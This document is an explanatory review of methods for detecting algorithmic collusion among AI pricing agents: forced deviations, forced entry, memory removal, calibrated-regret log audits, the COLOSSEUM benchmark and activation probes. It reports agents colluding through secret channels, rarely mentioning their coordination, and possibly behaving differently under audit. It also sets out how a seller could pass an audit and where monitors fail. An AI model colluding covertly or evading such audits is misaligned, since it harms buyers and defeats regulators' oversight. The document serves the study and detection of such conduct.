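*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) made forced deviation a standard test of algorithmic collusion. It used two Q-learning programs that sold competing products. Each program chose among 15 prices and received only the previous period's prices as input. For each possible input, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picked one at random.

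After the two programs in each of 1,000 separately trained pairs had settled on high prices, the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period and then gave it back control. The rival cut its own price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their original level after five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically costing the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

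Calvano et al. interpreted this as punishment. One of their better arguments is that after a small forced price cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. If they were merely drifting back to their usual prices, there is no obvious reason why they would move further away first.

But *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that the programs also start price wars when a rival raises its price, even though the increase benefits the other seller. The original team replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) that the collusion was still genuine, because textbook punishment strategies can also respond to price increases. They did find it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

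Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got the same pattern. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, and the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices would have returned to the same place from any starting point, so the return cannot show what caused the disturbance.

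Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable deviation against each program. The one-period undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as before, but the best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs never tried the deviations that would have been profitable. Calvano et al. had reported that about half of their pairs were playing best responses to each other, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe those earlier losses as one-step losses, whereas their own figure allows for a sequence of deviations. The two teams also trained their programs differently. Even so, a test that tries only one deviation is too weak to establish that deviating is unprofitable.

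Another difficulty is that honest sellers also respond to price cuts. Tran and Yu calculate that a firm interested only in current profit would answer a rival's cut in this pricing game with one 29% to 44% as large. They count only a larger response as punishment. Q-learning programs cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the rival had, well above that range.

That baseline also weakens some of the evidence on language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Fish and colleagues, who concluded from agents' written plans and actual prices that the agents avoided price cuts partly to avoid retaliation. But one would also expect prices to fall together if two sellers each considered only current profit.

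AI bidders can punish a deviation even when their costs differ. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes three scenarios in which bidders had unequal costs and one was forced to deviate. The bidders punished the deviation in the two scenarios with low demand, though unevenly in one. In the third, with medium demand and a large cost difference, the deviator kept its gain.

### Forced entry into A

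All these experiments changed prices, bids or trading orders. In a divided market, an investigator could do the equivalent by making Agent 2 sell 20 units of A for one round, which would lower the price of A to 60. The investigator would then watch what Agent 1 does in B.

If Agent 1 expected Agent 2 to keep selling 20 units of A, its most profitable response within that market would be an ordinary adjustment, cutting its own output from 60 units to 50. But if Agent 1 starts selling B only in the copy where Agent 2 entered A, then its absence from B depended on Agent 2's absence from A, which would be strong evidence of a mutual understanding.

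Agent 2's behavior after it regains control is also informative, provided it can still learn. If its cost is 75, it has just lost 300 and will leave. If its cost is 50, it has earned 200, and it might stay if it had never tried A before, but would probably withdraw if it had stayed out because it feared for its position in B.

The price-increase results suggest a control. In another copy of the market, the investigator could lower demand for A enough to bring its price down to 60 without any entry. If Agent 1 starts selling B in that copy too, it may be reacting to a bad round and not to its rival. Agents that can see their own market shares, like those of Lin and colleagues, could tell a fall in demand from a rival's entry.

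Forced entry can also miss an agent that stays out of a market for fear of retaliation that would never come. Tran and Yu trained some agents against a rival that always copied their last price. These agents learned to keep prices near the monopoly level, but never learned to punish price cuts. When two of them met, neither cut its price, even though the other would have ignored the cut. In a divided market, such agents would look as if they had never explored each other's markets. The investigator could check by making it impossible for Agent 1 to sell B and telling Agent 2 so. If Agent 2 then enters A, fear of retaliation was keeping it out, whether or not that fear was justified.

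The size of the deviation also matters. Tran and Yu trained agents against a cheating rival, and the agents learned to match price cuts. In later tests, however, cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% were not. An investigator who tried only a very small entry might wrongly conclude that nobody enforces the split.

### Removing memory and bringing in a newcomer

An agent can't punish a rival for past conduct it doesn't remember. Efficient specialists don't need that memory to stay in their current markets, because their costs are reason enough.

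Calvano et al. trained programs without memory and found profits only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that cared little about the future also became much more competitive. But other economists had found high prices among memoryless programs, and those prices can't have come from retaliation.

The 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues traces the disagreement to how the programs explore. Some start with unrealistically high estimates of what every price will earn and abandon each price after it earns less than estimated. Others try prices at random for a long time. In a market where cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2, memoryless programs that explored at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest profitable price available. Those that relied on high initial estimates settled well above cost. This supports Abada and Lambin's objection but also shows that the objection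 doesn't apply to every program that charges high prices.

Removing an agent's memory of its rival may not be enough. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that programs can keep prices high through punishments that don't depend on the rival's actions, with each program in effect punishing itself. The investigator therefore has to remove the agent's memory of its own past actions too.

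With language models, the investigator has to delete the agent's notes as well as the market history. If Agent 2 stays out of A because of an old note that A loses money, deleting the note might bring it back into A, just as deleting a threat would. To distinguish the two cases, the investigator could delete only the notes about the rival. If the belief that A loses money is in the model's trained weights, deleting notes won't change anything. The investigator also needs to tell a model without any history how price depends on output, or the model may start selling A out of ignorance.

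Replacing Agent 2 with a newcomer avoids some of these problems. The newcomer can be a simple formula that uses both products' costs and demand to choose the quantities that earn the most in the current round. It sells only B when its cost of making A is 75, but enters A immediately when that cost is 50. After entering, it earns 2,156 a round if Agent 1 reduces its output of A and stays out of B, compared with 1,444 if Agent 1 competes in both products. The newcomer's entry shows that A was worth entering, and the response to it shows whether Agent 1 was guarding that market.

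In simulations from *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov), more sophisticated algorithms exploited ones that only seemed to collude. The Lopes de Moraes and De Losso experiment also paired programs from different training runs, with learning switched off. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. These programs had learned to coordinate with one particular partner, so a regulator might break up some coordination just by making firms retrain or replace their agents separately. But coordination can recover if the programs keep learning. When Calvano et al. paired programs that had not trained together and left learning on, profits fell sharply and then partly recovered.

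### Auditing the logs

A program that behaves well in a test may behave differently in the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning and proposes auditing the data that a pricing program records while in use.

Their measure is calibrated regret. For each price that a seller charged, the auditor asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging the best alternative in all of those rounds, if its rivals had acted exactly as they did. In symbols,

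R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price charged in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit that a price of p would have earned in that round, and σ is any rule for replacing one price with another.

For example, a seller with a unit cost of 50 can tell busy days from ordinary ones. It charges 80 on busy days and 70 on ordinary days.

| Price charged | Share of rounds | Sales at 60 | Sales at 70 | Sales at 80 |
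|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (ordinary days) | 60% | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 (busy days) | 40% | 40 | 35 | 30 |

On busy days the seller earns 900, and neither of the other prices would earn more. On ordinary days it earns 400 but could have earned 500 by charging 60. Its calibrated regret is therefore 0.6 × 100, or 60 a round.

A simpler test would compare the seller with one that charged the same price every day. The best single price is 80, which earns an average of 540, so this seller, which averages 600, would pass easily. Hartline and colleagues use the stricter comparison because a seller could otherwise use what it knows about demand to hide collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that two sellers with excessive prices can also pass the simpler test when neither has any private information.

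The measure holds rivals' behaviour fixed, so it doesn't excuse an agent that holds back for fear of retaliation. If Agent 2 could make A for 50 but sells none, its regret is 200 a round, whether it fears retaliation or never learned to sell A. The audit can't distinguish these two cases. The paper accepts this limit, arguing that programs that optimize well are easy to get, so a firm has no good business reason to use one that doesn't.

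### How an absent seller could pass

A log records sales only at the price the seller charged. The 2024 version of the audit therefore required sellers to try every price now and then. The 2025 version drops that requirement and instead assumes the worst case for prices the seller didn't try. It assumes the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as it did at the next lower price it tried, or would have sold to everyone if it tried nothing lower.

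This could give honest specialists an easy way to explain why they don't sell a good. Suppose the agents post whole-number prices for identical goods, Agent 1 charges 70 for A, and Agent 2's cost is 75. If Agent 2 never offers A, the auditor has to assume it could have sold to everyone at 99. But Agent 2 could offer A at 76 in a small, random share of rounds. Nobody would buy, so the auditor could conclude that nobody would have bought at higher prices, and Agent 2 would make no profit at 75 or below. An agent with a cost of 50 can't produce similar evidence by offering A at 51, because buyers would accept. It would have to persuade the auditor that its cost was about 70 or more.

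The audit's main weakness is that it depends on how precisely the auditor knows the seller's cost. A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost that the auditor considers plausible. The seller in the table above has no regret if its cost is between 53.3 and 60, so an auditor who knows only that the cost is between 45 and 60 would have to pass it.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with Q-learning programs. The sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit at its true cost and pass at the assumed one. Its collusive prices happened to look like the competitive prices of a seller with higher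 costs, even though the programs hadn't misreported anything. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, and note that software vendors could be required to log the costs their programs use.

Passing therefore shows that a seller responded well to its market, given some plausible cost, but not that buyers got a good deal. For example, if Agent 2's cost were 75, it would pass even though buyers of A paid the monopoly price of 70.

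The audit also needs a great deal of data. With ten possible prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, and a regret threshold of 1% of the highest price, the published formula gives about 170 billion rounds for 95% confidence. This figure is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation used a million rounds, but according to the paper, the method currently suits online markets with very frequent sales.

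### Comparing agents with their team's objective

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are supposed to cooperate, for instance in assigning software tasks or transferring hospital patients. Each scenario has a known formula for the whole team's score. The researchers use it to calculate regret, which is how far a group's choices lower that score below what it would be without collusion. A language model separately reads the agents' conversations for signs of collusion.

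Researchers gave some agents a secret channel without asking them to misuse it. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. In other cases, agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose non-collusive actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

The agents' conversations are hard to judge on their own. In one message that the paper presents as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells another which task it is taking and adds, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" The researchers describe the language as fairly benign, and the message could just as well be sensible specialization. The effect on the team's score is better evidence, because a division of tasks that helps the team produces no regret, even if the agents arranged it secretly.

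In that sense, *COLOSSEUM* separates harmful coordination from useful coordination, but only after someone has chosen the team's objective. Suppose we applied the same measure to the split of A and B at costs of 40 and 50. If the objective is the agents' combined profit, the monopoly split is ideal and ordinary competition falls short by 711 a round. If the objective is buyers' surplus, with ordinary competition as the reference, the split falls short by 889. The choice of objective therefore reverses the result, and the agents' choices cannot show which objective is right.

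Agents can also lower the team's score without colluding, for example by misunderstanding their task. Nakamura and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the score with that of the same system operating normally, instead of with a perfect solution. But a secret channel might also lower the score by distracting or confusing the agents.

### Looking inside the agents

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* uses activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, to detect collusion. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take these numbers as input, on labelled examples of agents that had or hadn't been instructed to collude. They then combined the probe scores of all the agents in a group to judge whether some of them were colluding.

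The probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a blackjack task in which agents used hidden signals to count cards, using the best way of combining scores for each of four models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 collusive runs even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. No single way of combining the probes' scores was best everywhere, though, and anyone using them on a new market would have to pick one in advance.

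The probes' training carried over only partly to cases where agents had started colluding without instructions, and results there were weaker. A working method would be most valuable in these cases, because in one such environment the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

The probes also depend on the labels in their training data. If every collusive example involves agents that know they are deceiving someone, a probe may learn to recognize secrecy or deception rather than harm to buyers. It could then flag two agents that privately agree on a useful division of labour, and miss two that restrict output without any sense of wrongdoing. A fairer test would compare agents whose secret coordination benefits buyers with agents whose secret coordination harms them.

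Even a probe that passed that test would need access to the activations of every agent it monitors, and rival firms using closed models may be unable to provide that access. Q-learning programs like those in Calvano et al. have no activations to read, only a table of estimated profits.
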